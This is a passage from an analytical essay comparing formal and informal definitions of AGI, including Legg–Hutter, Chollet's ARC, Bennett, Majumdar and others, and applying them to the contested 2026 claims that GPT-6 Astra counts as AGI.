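| Original | 2 | 5 | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 |
| With a maze instruction | 5 | 2 | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 | 2⁻² = 0.25 |

Agent A is eight times as intelligent as agent B on the original machine but only one-eighth as intelligent on the other, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that K depended on the machine, but they thought the dependence was slight. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through a fixed translation program, so switching machines raises K by at most the translator's length. For a file whose shortest description is a million bits long, a 100-bit translator hardly matters. But the intelligence formula puts K in an exponent, so a 20-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. The simplest environments also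 carry the most weight, and a few bits make the largest relative difference to their K.

Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious the problem was and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their simplest construction uses an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it gets the full reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets none. A valid set of weights can give this environment 99.9 percent of the total. Any agent that starts with the heavenly action then scores at least 0.999, however stupid it is otherwise, and any agent that starts with the other action scores at most 0.001.

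The choice of weights also determines which action leads to heaven, so Leike and Hutter could make even AIXI score close to zero while other agents scored close to one. They also proved that, for any program, some choice of machine brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes, so even a program that does nothing can be rated almost the most intelligent agent possible.

Leike and Hutter proved that if E includes all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards what the weaker one does at the point where their actions differ and punishes the alternative. We therefore can't avoid the weights by ranking agents only in clear cases, where every choice of machine would give the same order.

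Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and it would be odd to judge intelligence by one of them, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily machines simulate each other, but he proved that the average he needed does not exist. We could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard. The requirement also might not exclude the unnatural machines. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, a machine that leaves ordinary environments about a thousandth of the total weight needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

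Some reference machines may be more sensible than others. Researchers could agree on one ordinary programming language, which would give every agent a definite score, even if nobody could calculate it exactly. But a claim about "all agents with a universal intelligence above 0.5" would still have to name the language, because the choice of language affects which agents score above 0.5.

### Efficiency at acquiring skill

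François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, thought a universal scale of intelligence was the wrong goal. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that intelligence can only be measured over a particular range of tasks, and that the range people care about is the human one. He also thought most AI researchers were wrong to measure skill within that range.

Skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can supply it themselves. They can write their own knowledge of a task into a program, as the builders of Deep Blue did, or give the program enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's program Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found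 reliable ways to beat it. Chollet pointed out that a lookup table that finds the most similar past situation and repeats the stored response could master any video game if its developers recorded enough situations, but would have almost no ability to cope with anything else.

So Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account three things:

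- its *priors*, meaning what it knew before it started
- its *experience*, meaning how much practice it got
- the *generalization difficulty* of the tasks, meaning how far they differ from what it practiced

Suppose two programs start with no information about a card game, and each plays 20 hands. If one then wins 70 percent of its games and the other 55 percent, the first is more intelligent over that narrow range. If the weaker program then plays a million hands and overtakes the other, it has become more skilled, but its intelligence in Chollet's sense hasn't changed.

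Chollet's definition is hard to apply to a language model because people can disagree about where the model's experience begins. Chollet separates the learner from the "skill program" that it produces. In his example of a neural network for games, the learner is the training procedure and the finished network is its product. On that view, a language model is the product of an extremely inefficient learner, which needed a large part of the internet as training data. But a finished language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, so one can also treat the model itself as the learner and its training data as priors. In that case, it may be very efficient. Chollet argues that a fair test should assume a fixed set of priors, and that nobody should use it to compare people with systems whose priors go beyond that set.

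The priors Chollet proposed come from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge. According to the theory, people are born with a basic sense of number and geometry and an expectation that the world contains lasting objects and agents with goals. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles that require no other prior knowledge. The player sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

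### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version of the test and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The puzzles are now small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. An AI system is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win, so it has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess what counts as winning, and plan its moves. The games avoid letters, numerals and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Later levels are harder because they combine ideas from earlier ones, which is why ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists carrying lessons forward among the skills the games require.

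The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the system's number of moves and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets (1/2)² = 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and fails the fifth would therefore score

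(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15 ≈ 47 percent.

Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error. The foundation also checked that random play would rarely make progress, and it limited the credit a system can get for beating the baseline so that one lucky shortcut doesn't distort the average.

Moves are a convenient unit because people and machines both make them, but counting moves ignores how long a system reasons between them and how much data its developers trained it on. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures efficiency only from the start of a game. This is close to treating the finished model as the learner, and it will not satisfy anyone who, like Joscha Bach, thinks an intelligent system shouldn't need to train on internet text first.

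The foundation states that humans can solve all of the environments, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. It recruited ten people to try each environment and kept the environment if at least two of them finished every level. In many environments, more than two people did so.

Developers can train a model to do well even on a test like this by giving it huge numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation believes that they did so on its first two tests, whether deliberately or not. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own numbering of colors in its written reasoning, although the foundation's instructions had not mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 environments and kept 110 private. It made the private ones harder and gave them different mechanics so that practice on the public ones would be less useful.

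Aguilera Briones objects more basically that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses a similar doubt about the definition itself, while granting that learning efficiently is at least one sign of intelligence. Both points seem right, though the foundation has a partial answer. Progress on its first test remained slow for years while language models got much larger, then jumped when developers introduced models that reason step by step, which is some evidence that the test tracks a real ability. But a definition that includes *any* skill a human can acquire covers learning a language, a trade or a friend's sense of humor, and grid games are a small sample of those skills. The foundation itself treats its tests as measures of a remaining gap and replaces them as systems improve. When ARC-AGI-3 launched,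 the leading models scored below 1 percent. Within six months, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels in one setup.

### The artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, treats intelligence as a property of software. A program does nothing until hardware runs it, and whether the result counts as a success depends on the surroundings, including the people who judge it. A program that succeeds may therefore fail if the hardware or the judges change. Bennett calls ignoring this dependence "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. Relying on a reference machine is one example, since the machine stands between the program and the world. Chollet's formal theory has the same weakness because it also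 measures complexity on a fixed machine.

Bennett instead looks at the whole system, including its body, and asks which tasks it can complete. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus more. Adaptability includes using little data and energy. Bennett defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" could decide what is worth investigating, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

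This ordering needs no weights, so nobody can reverse it by choosing a different machine. But it leaves many systems unranked. For example, a system that can do chemistry and translation is neither more nor less adaptable than one that can do chemistry and plumbing. If an AGI must complete every task that a human scientist can, one missing ability disqualifies it, and "a human scientist" could mean a mathematician or a field biologist who tags seabirds. Bennett's comparison group is also much more skilled than the members of the public who tested ARC-AGI-3.

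Bennett thinks an artificial scientist requires autonomy, agency and motives, so a system that did brilliant research but only on the questions people gave it might not qualify. This matters for claims about control because the conclusion that AGI will have its own aims is partly built into Bennett's definition, as it is into Pennachin and Goertzel's. Legg and Hutter's measure leaves open whether AGI will have its own aims, because the environment determines what earns a reward and the agent's score reflects only how much reward it obtains.

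### Whether intelligence can be general

Some critics think it is pointless to argue over the right definition of general intelligence because no such thing exists. As mathematical evidence, they usually cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. These theorems imply that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

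For example, suppose a program sees three days of weather, each either sunny or rainy, and has to predict the fourth. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible four-day sequences. Each of the eight possible three-day histories continues with sun in one sequence and rain in another, so any prediction is right in exactly one of the two. Every prediction rule, including "tomorrow will be like today" and its opposite, therefore succeeds in 8 of the 16 sequences.

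The result depends on counting all 16 sequences equally. In places where weather tends to persist, sequences with long runs of sun or rain are more common, and "like today" beats its opposite. Chollet notes that the theorem assumes an even spread over all problems, which doesn't fit a universe with particular laws of physics. Legg and Hutter's weights are also uneven. The theorems rule out a learner that does better than chance without assuming anything about the world, but not one whose assumptions hold across nearly everything that people, or anyone else in this universe, might want to do.

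Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, rely on the theorems more heavily in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that even humans are not general. In their view, people evolved to be good at what helped them survive, such as walking and recognizing things, and mistake this for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, loses to programs that are not hard to write, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards.

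They reject most existing definitions of AGI for failing one of three requirements: a definition should describe something possible, be consistent, and allow people to measure progress. They argue that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they call something general when it isn't. Legg and Hutter's definition, they argue, describes something impossible, because a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

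The argument about energy is weak, because how much a system can do with limited resources depends on how much its tasks have in common. A pocket calculator uses one method to add any two numbers that fit on its screen, so it doesn't need to set aside energy for each sum. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they don't. Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't require strong performance everywhere, since it gives every agent a score, including those that perform poorly.

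Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* in place of AGI. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect these systems to specialize, and write that different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry folding, for example.

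Like Chollet's, the proposal usefully separates learning from existing skill. But its standard is higher than that of almost any definition of AGI, since it requires a system to be able to surpass people at everything they do. Testers would also have to keep up with an ever-growing list of tasks, a problem the group finds in OpenAI's definition. Speed of learning is easier to measure than skill only after someone has chosen what the system should learn. The group leaves open how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful.

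LeCun had stated this view before, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk argue that brains are general in the way a Turing machine is, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

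Both sides choose an awkward standard. An old laptop is also general in the Turing sense, apart from its limited memory, but nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. And no physical system could handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so if "general" meant handling all of them, it would never apply to anything. Chollet's comparison with physical fitness is more helpful. People who run well tend to swim and climb well too, so "fit" is a useful word even though the fittest person alive could not survive on the surface of Venus. Intelligence can likewise be general over a wide range of tasks without extending to all of them.

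The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems call for different abilities, some of which work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their changing minds make them poor at long-term planning. Gopnik expects similar trade-offs in machines. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan questions the statistical evidence for a general factor in human intelligence, arguing that intelligence tests reflect what a particular culture values at a particular time. A teenager who passes calculus today can do something that almost no one could do in the past, but may be no more intelligent than people were then.

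Gopnik's trade-offs are a good reason to doubt that any one system will be best at everything. They are a weaker objection to definitions that require only competence. An adult who learns more slowly than a four-year-old can still learn a language, and a company can employ both quick learners and careful planners. A machine might likewise combine parts with different strengths, as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

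If Gopnik were right that nothing could ever be AGI, universal claims about it would be useless. "No AGI can be controlled" and "Every AGI can be controlled" would both be true, because there would be no AGI to serve as a counterexample to either.

### What a claim that something is AGI leaves out

Majumdar takes a less drastic position, which is that calling a system AGI is neither true nor false until one adds some information. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, lists four things that a speaker has to specify:

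- a *task family*, the set of tasks under consideration
- a *task distribution*, how often each task comes up
- a *performance measure*, how to score the results
- a *resource budget*, such as limits on computing power, time, practice and tools

The distribution of tasks can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a system completes 99 percent of office tasks and 20 percent of household repairs, and the pass mark is 90 percent overall. If office tasks make up 95 percent of the total, it completes 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 95 percent and passes. If the two kinds are equally common, it completes 59.5 percent and fails. Majumdar's proof of the theorem works the same way, first putting all the weight on a task that the system does well and then all of it on one that it does badly.

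An incomplete claim may still have meaning. People call a car fast without saying whether they mean on a racetrack or in traffic, and listeners usually work it out. Someone who says that AGI will arrive by 2030 may have OpenAI's definition in mind, or Mollick's, and we can ask which. Most such forecasts are only vague, and adding a definition would fix them, though Majumdar calls them category errors. A speaker can also make a claim about a whole range of distributions, as long as the range is clear. But requiring good average results under *every* distribution doesn't work. One possible distribution consists entirely of the system's worst task, so this requirement amounts to judging the system by that task alone.

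Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile. A system counts as broad if its failure rate stays below some limit, and the theorem is supposed to show that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can raise the failure rate above that limit. The proof replaces a share of the tasks with one that the system always fails. But the proof works only if that share is larger than the permitted failure rate, so the changes can't be arbitrarily small.

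Suppose the limit on failures is 5 percent. A system that currently fails 2 percent of tasks will exceed it only after about 3.1 percent of the tasks have been replaced in this hostile way, since 0.969 × 2 + 3.1 ≈ 5. A system that fails 4.9 percent of tasks will exceed it after a change of only about 0.1 percent. Small changes matter for systems that barely pass, as they would with any pass mark. A related robustness theorem has a similar gap. Under it, a guarantee counts as broken if a disturbance makes the system worse at any share of tasks, however small, but that follows only if the guarantee allowed no failures.

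In practice, AI systems can be more fragile than the theorem suggests, but for a different reason. While developing ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build test setups around a few of the public games, then tried the setups on the others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. To a person, these would look like two small puzzle games that differ in their details. OpenAI Five had similar trouble when opponents used unusual strategies.

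The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because its measure of distance counts only the share of tasks replaced and ignores how similar the new tasks are to the old ones. Rewording every question on an exam is the largest change possible by this measure, although a good student would hardly notice. Swapping 1 percent of the questions for impossible ones is a tiny change. Only experiments on particular systems can show whether tasks that look alike to people are also alike for the system, which is what matters in practice. The results may also improve. The foundation doesn't put scores from the public games on its official leaderboard, so GPT-6 Astra presumably earned its high scores on games with unfamiliar mechanics.

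Those scores also show that the resources available to a system can matter as much as the tasks. Buntz (2026) reported in R&D World that Astra came close to a perfect score only with the software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

After the four specifications, Majumdar adds nine conditions that a system must meet to count as AGI. Most concern abilities, such as learning new tasks, combining old skills and using tools. The last is that the system rarely violates its constraints, including any safety constraints. A highly capable system that often ignored its safety rules would not be AGI in Majumdar's sense, so nobody could cite it as an example of AGI out of control. Yet a system could meet the condition and still be dangerous. If the permitted rate is one violation per thousand tasks, a system that handles a million tasks a day could break its rules a thousand times daily.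 The condition also doesn't distinguish trivial violations from catastrophic ones.

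## Why one system gets several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case for these definitions. OpenAI and several outside groups published its results. Prominent people publicly disagreed about whether it was AGI, though they mostly agreed about what it had done.

### The argument in September 2026

Greg Brockman described AGI's arrival in several ways around Astra's release on September 3. Information Age reported that he told a press briefing it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to "cross most people's AGI threshold", which is partly a prediction about how people will use the word. AGI Society attributes a stronger statement to the same interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there." But *OpenAI's AGI Eras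 Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a news report in which Brockman, asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, answered that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman came closest to a definition in the Stratechery interview. He said the real question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and that how its memory works is a detail. A spam filter that learns which messages its owner deletes fits that description, so he must have had something far more demanding in mind, but he did not say how much a system must learn or adapt to qualify.

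Huang's post that "AGI has arrived" was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of its processors and, as Revell reported, 400,000 more were on the way. That doesn't make Huang wrong, but he offered no test that others could check.

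Others at OpenAI used the term differently. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". A month before the launch, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said that society might already be in an AGI era without fully recognizing it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*).

The replies were skeptical about the label but fairly admiring of the model. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus was pleased that Astra built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had long recommended, but he denied that success on a test with "AGI" in its name proved Astra was AGI. He pointed instead to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making a Nobel-caliber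 discovery, and they had agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had managed any of them.

AGI Society compared Astra with proposed tests going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) distinguished six meanings of "AGI" and settled on "Proto-AGI".

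### Two scores on one test

The most widely quoted evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that ARC Prize uses to measure learning. In ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra could keep only its own notes. The adapted setup added two features that OpenAI had built for its models. One preserves hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, compaction, condenses a long session so that the model can keep going. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

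OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100 percent in the adapted setup. In the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about triple, by OpenAI's account |
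| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup tests a model with the same minimal interface as every competitor, so the score depends partly on how well the model selects what to write down. The adapted setup tests the model with the memory features its developer designed for it. These features made more difference than extra reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup, well above its best standard score.

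ARC Prize now publishes both results, but it wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Astra fell short by that criterion. One can argue for judging it by the adapted setup instead, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Someone who lost their train of thought after every move and had only notes to go by would do much worse. In this respect the adapted setup is closer to the conditions under which people took the test, though the standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models.

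TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9 percent belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But the article also notes that any developer can turn on the harness features, so customers can buy the combination too. Its stronger objection is that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different setups. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement. If OpenAI measured the threefold improvement on comparable games, Sol would score roughly 23 percent in the adapted setup.

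Even a perfect score would be limited evidence of generality. TNW reports that Nvidia built a setup in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, up from 30.2 percent. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition with a program that runs offline and scored 72.56 percent. That is higher than Astra's standard score, although the conditions differed. Hardly anyone would call a program built for a puzzle competition AGI. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

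The score also leaves out cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra's best run cost $18,817. Even if that run covered all 110 private games, it cost about $171 per game, almost ten times what a person received for attempting and finishing one. Astra used fewer moves than people did, but someone judging by cost would not call it more efficient.

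### Results that belong to other models

Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model found the proof, and that Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the argument. It would support a claim that *OpenAI* has AGI if several models can count as a single system.

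Evidence from older models has the same problem, though it is easier to overlook. AGI Society's table lists results on Turing's imitation game from earlier GPT models but none from Astra. Astra can probably converse at least as well as those models, but newer models don't improve at everything. TNW reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than Sol on customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Results for GPT-6.2 Astra likewise can't show what the September model could do.

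### Astra under each definition

Most of the definitions give no clear verdict on Astra, because nobody has run the test they would require.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended abilities beyond what developers trained directly | Met | They thought language models met it in 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging level | Met | Chatbots of 2023 qualified |
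| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Untested | Nobody has settled which tasks count |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most valuable work | Untested | Partial evidence, mostly unfavorable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 percent on ten mental abilities | Untested, but almost certainly not met | It often guesses when it doesn't know |
| Burnell and colleagues: a profile of ten faculties | Untested | Many of the tests didn't exist in March 2026 |
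| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | No verdict possible | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no pass mark |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not met in the standard setup | 62.7 percent; the games cover few human skills |
| Bennett: adapts as generally as a human scientist | Untested | It has helped prove new theorems |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten set tasks | Not met at launch | No known successes |
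| Strict reading of "any intellectual task a human can do" | Not met | 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam |

The last row refers to a collection of very hard questions written by many specialists, each of whom could answer their own. A system that matched the best person at every task would therefore get nearly all the questions right.

OpenAI's Charter is the most awkward case because it is the company's own standard. An October 2026 EconoTimes article about Astra's two scores points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test the company designed to compare AI with experienced professionals on their paid work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, does give other results for practical work. Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, 41.4 percent on a test of automating business tasks, and 40.9 percent on OpenAI's internal data science tasks.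 These scores don't settle whether Astra meets the Charter's standard, because without human results on the same tasks, a score of 41 percent could be better or worse than an average employee's.

Other evidence suggests that Astra didn't meet the Charter's standard. Epoch AI later tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none did its staff's work as well as it expects an employee to. On a set of tasks that Artificial Analysis weights by economic importance, Astra's rating was about 80 points below Sol's, according to TNW. The ratings use the Elo system, in which an 80-point gap means judges would prefer the higher-rated model's work about 61 percent of the time. Astra gained about as much on longer office tasks, so its overall effect on paid work is hard to judge.

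Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the main obstacles are memory and accuracy. Full marks require a system to recall facts without inventing any. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should decline to answer, and Astra's rate was 51 percent. That is much better than Sol's 92 percent but still far too high for full marks. On memory, OpenAI reports that Astra can keep searchable notes during very long coding sessions, but Hendrycks and colleagues might not give it credit for them.

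Astra's scientific work is better evidence that it meets Bennett's standard than its game scores are. Mathematicians had known for about a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the limit to 240. Astra helped bring it down to 186. But Bennett's artificial scientist also decides what is worth investigating. According to Bauschard, Knoop sees this as the main remaining gap. ARC Prize plans to focus on it in its next test. Demis Hassabis has suggested a particularly hard version of such a test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it came up with general relativity.

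### Earlier claims of arrival

The same thing had happened with GPT-4. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of that model. They tested it on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects, and concluded that one could reasonably see it as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They also reported that it planned poorly and couldn't learn from experience after training. Later verdicts on models of that generation ranged from full AGI to 27 percent of it, depending on the definition.

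Aguilera Briones cites the Sparks paper as a case in which people largely agreed on what a model could do but not on whether the model amounted to general intelligence. This is mostly right but slightly oversimplified, because outsiders had no access to the early version that Microsoft tested and had to take some of the findings on trust.

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They reasoned that we attribute general intelligence to people because of what they can do, without requiring them to be perfect, master every subject or outdo everyone else. They also argued that a machine doesn't have to think the way humans do to be generally intelligent. They concluded that existing language models qualify by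 these standards.

Chen and colleagues are right that no one is good at everything, and this is a good answer to anyone who cites a single silly mistake as proof that a model isn't intelligent. But it doesn't show where the minimum for AGI should be. A person who forgot each day's work overnight would struggle to keep most jobs, and some definitions of AGI treat the ability to retain what one learns as essential.

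Aguilera Briones made a more systematic comparison, using the similar claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The comparison sorted definitions into five families by what they measure, and added the position that the question has no yes-or-no answer. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on capability levels, mental tests and learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

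The comparison to "a well-educated adult" also makes the claim sound convincing because it suggests a high standard, while "many tasks" is easy to satisfy. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison group but require a system to match it on everything they test, which is far harder. Aguilera Briones worked alone to choose and score the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so another reviewer might sort them differently. Astra's results would also make the verdict on learning efficiency closer than it was then.

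### A boundary that blurs up close

One explanation for the differing verdicts is that "AGI" is vague, and nobody noticed until AI got near the boundary. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has compared this to driving to Chicago. A driver 500 miles away can say "I'm going to Chicago" and everyone knows which way to turn. Once the driver reaches the outskirts, they have to decide whether "Chicago" means the city limits, the business district or a friend's apartment.

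In 2010 no machine met any serious definition of AGI, so people could agree that AGI didn't exist without agreeing on what it was. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Ordinary vagueness usually concerns a single scale. Two people may disagree about whether someone is tall and still agree about which of two people is taller. With AGI, people can disagree even about which system is closer to it. Astra did far better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 and worse on the economically weighted tasks. On Artificial Analysis's general index, the two models were almost level, at 61.2 and 60.9. Someone who cares about learning will call Astra a big step toward AGI, while someone who cares about paid work may call it hardly a step.

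The driving comparison allows for this, since roads enter a city from different sides, but the problem is then more than a blurry edge. The comparison also suggests that the argument will end, because a driver who has reached the friend's apartment is in Chicago by anyone's standard. Similarly, if a future system satisfied every definition that can be satisfied, there would be little left to argue about.

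### Banning the word

Or people may agree about Astra and disagree only about what "AGI" means. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to check. The two sides stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence relevant to the original argument that they still disagree about. If they can't find one, the dispute was purely verbal. They can also give each meaning its own label, such as "AGI₁" for a system that outperforms people at most paid work and "AGI₂" for one that learns new skills as efficiently as people do.

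The results for Astra vary between pairs of speakers. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with language models, and Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should need much less data. If both avoid the words "AGI" and "intelligent", they can agree that the models do many things nobody trained them to do and that they needed an enormous amount of text. Their disagreement about AGI looks mostly verbal, although they may still differ on which of these facts matters more.

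Marcus and Brockman do disagree about Astra's practical abilities. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Brockman told Stratechery that its ability to use computers was already changing how people at OpenAI work and would help many other companies. Researchers can test how well Astra handles such tasks without mentioning AGI. Brockman and Knoop, by contrast, may not disagree about much. Knoop sees no evidence that Astra can invent new research programs, and in the interview Brockman didn't claim that it can.

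Rebecca Johnson's objection to the Charter also still stands after the ban. She told Information Age that defining AGI by economic value gives too little weight to care, ethical judgment and democratic reasoning. This is a disagreement about what people should value, so no test of Astra could settle it.

One weakness of the method is that a banned word can return under another name. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark. Astra improved part of a bound on large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years. The two sides could have the same kind of argument about whether that was creative, and they would then have to ban "creative" as well. A verbal dispute can also be important, because a contract or a law may use the disputed word.

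### Disagreement that evidence won't end

Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an "essentially contested concept". Gallie introduced the idea in a 1956 lecture, with art and democracy among his examples. He imagined a sport in which the champion is the team that plays best, not the one that wins the most games. Some fans admire speed and others admire technique, so they never agree on the champion, and each group keeps trying to convert the others. The fans all understand the word "champion" but disagree about what makes for good play.

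AGI meets most of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. Calling a system intelligent is partly praise, intelligence has many components that people can rank differently, and its meaning has changed as technology has developed. People who use the term also know that others use it differently, as Brockman acknowledged.

AGI fits Gallie's other conditions less well. He required rival users to accept a common model of the achievement, as people who disagree about democracy might all look back to the same revolutions. The obvious candidate is the human mind, but Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't refer to people, and Yann LeCun and his co-authors deny that human intelligence is general. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. Gallie also thought competition between rival uses should help develop the achievement. ARC Prize's series of tests may do this,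 but it is hard to see how Huang's post could.

If Gallie's account applies, more evidence about AI should not be enough to end the argument. September's events offer some support for this. Huang had announced AGI earlier in the year, Achiam thought the era might have begun before Astra existed, and Agüera y Arcas had made up his mind in 2023. But a few weeks are too short a test, and a simpler explanation for some of the disagreement is that companies selling AI and the chips it runs on benefit when people believe AGI has arrived. Not everyone is contesting the concept in Gallie's sense, either. Morris and colleagues were content to let people choose a level and say which one they meant, which would soon end an argument among sports fans about who the champion is.

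### Replacing the concept

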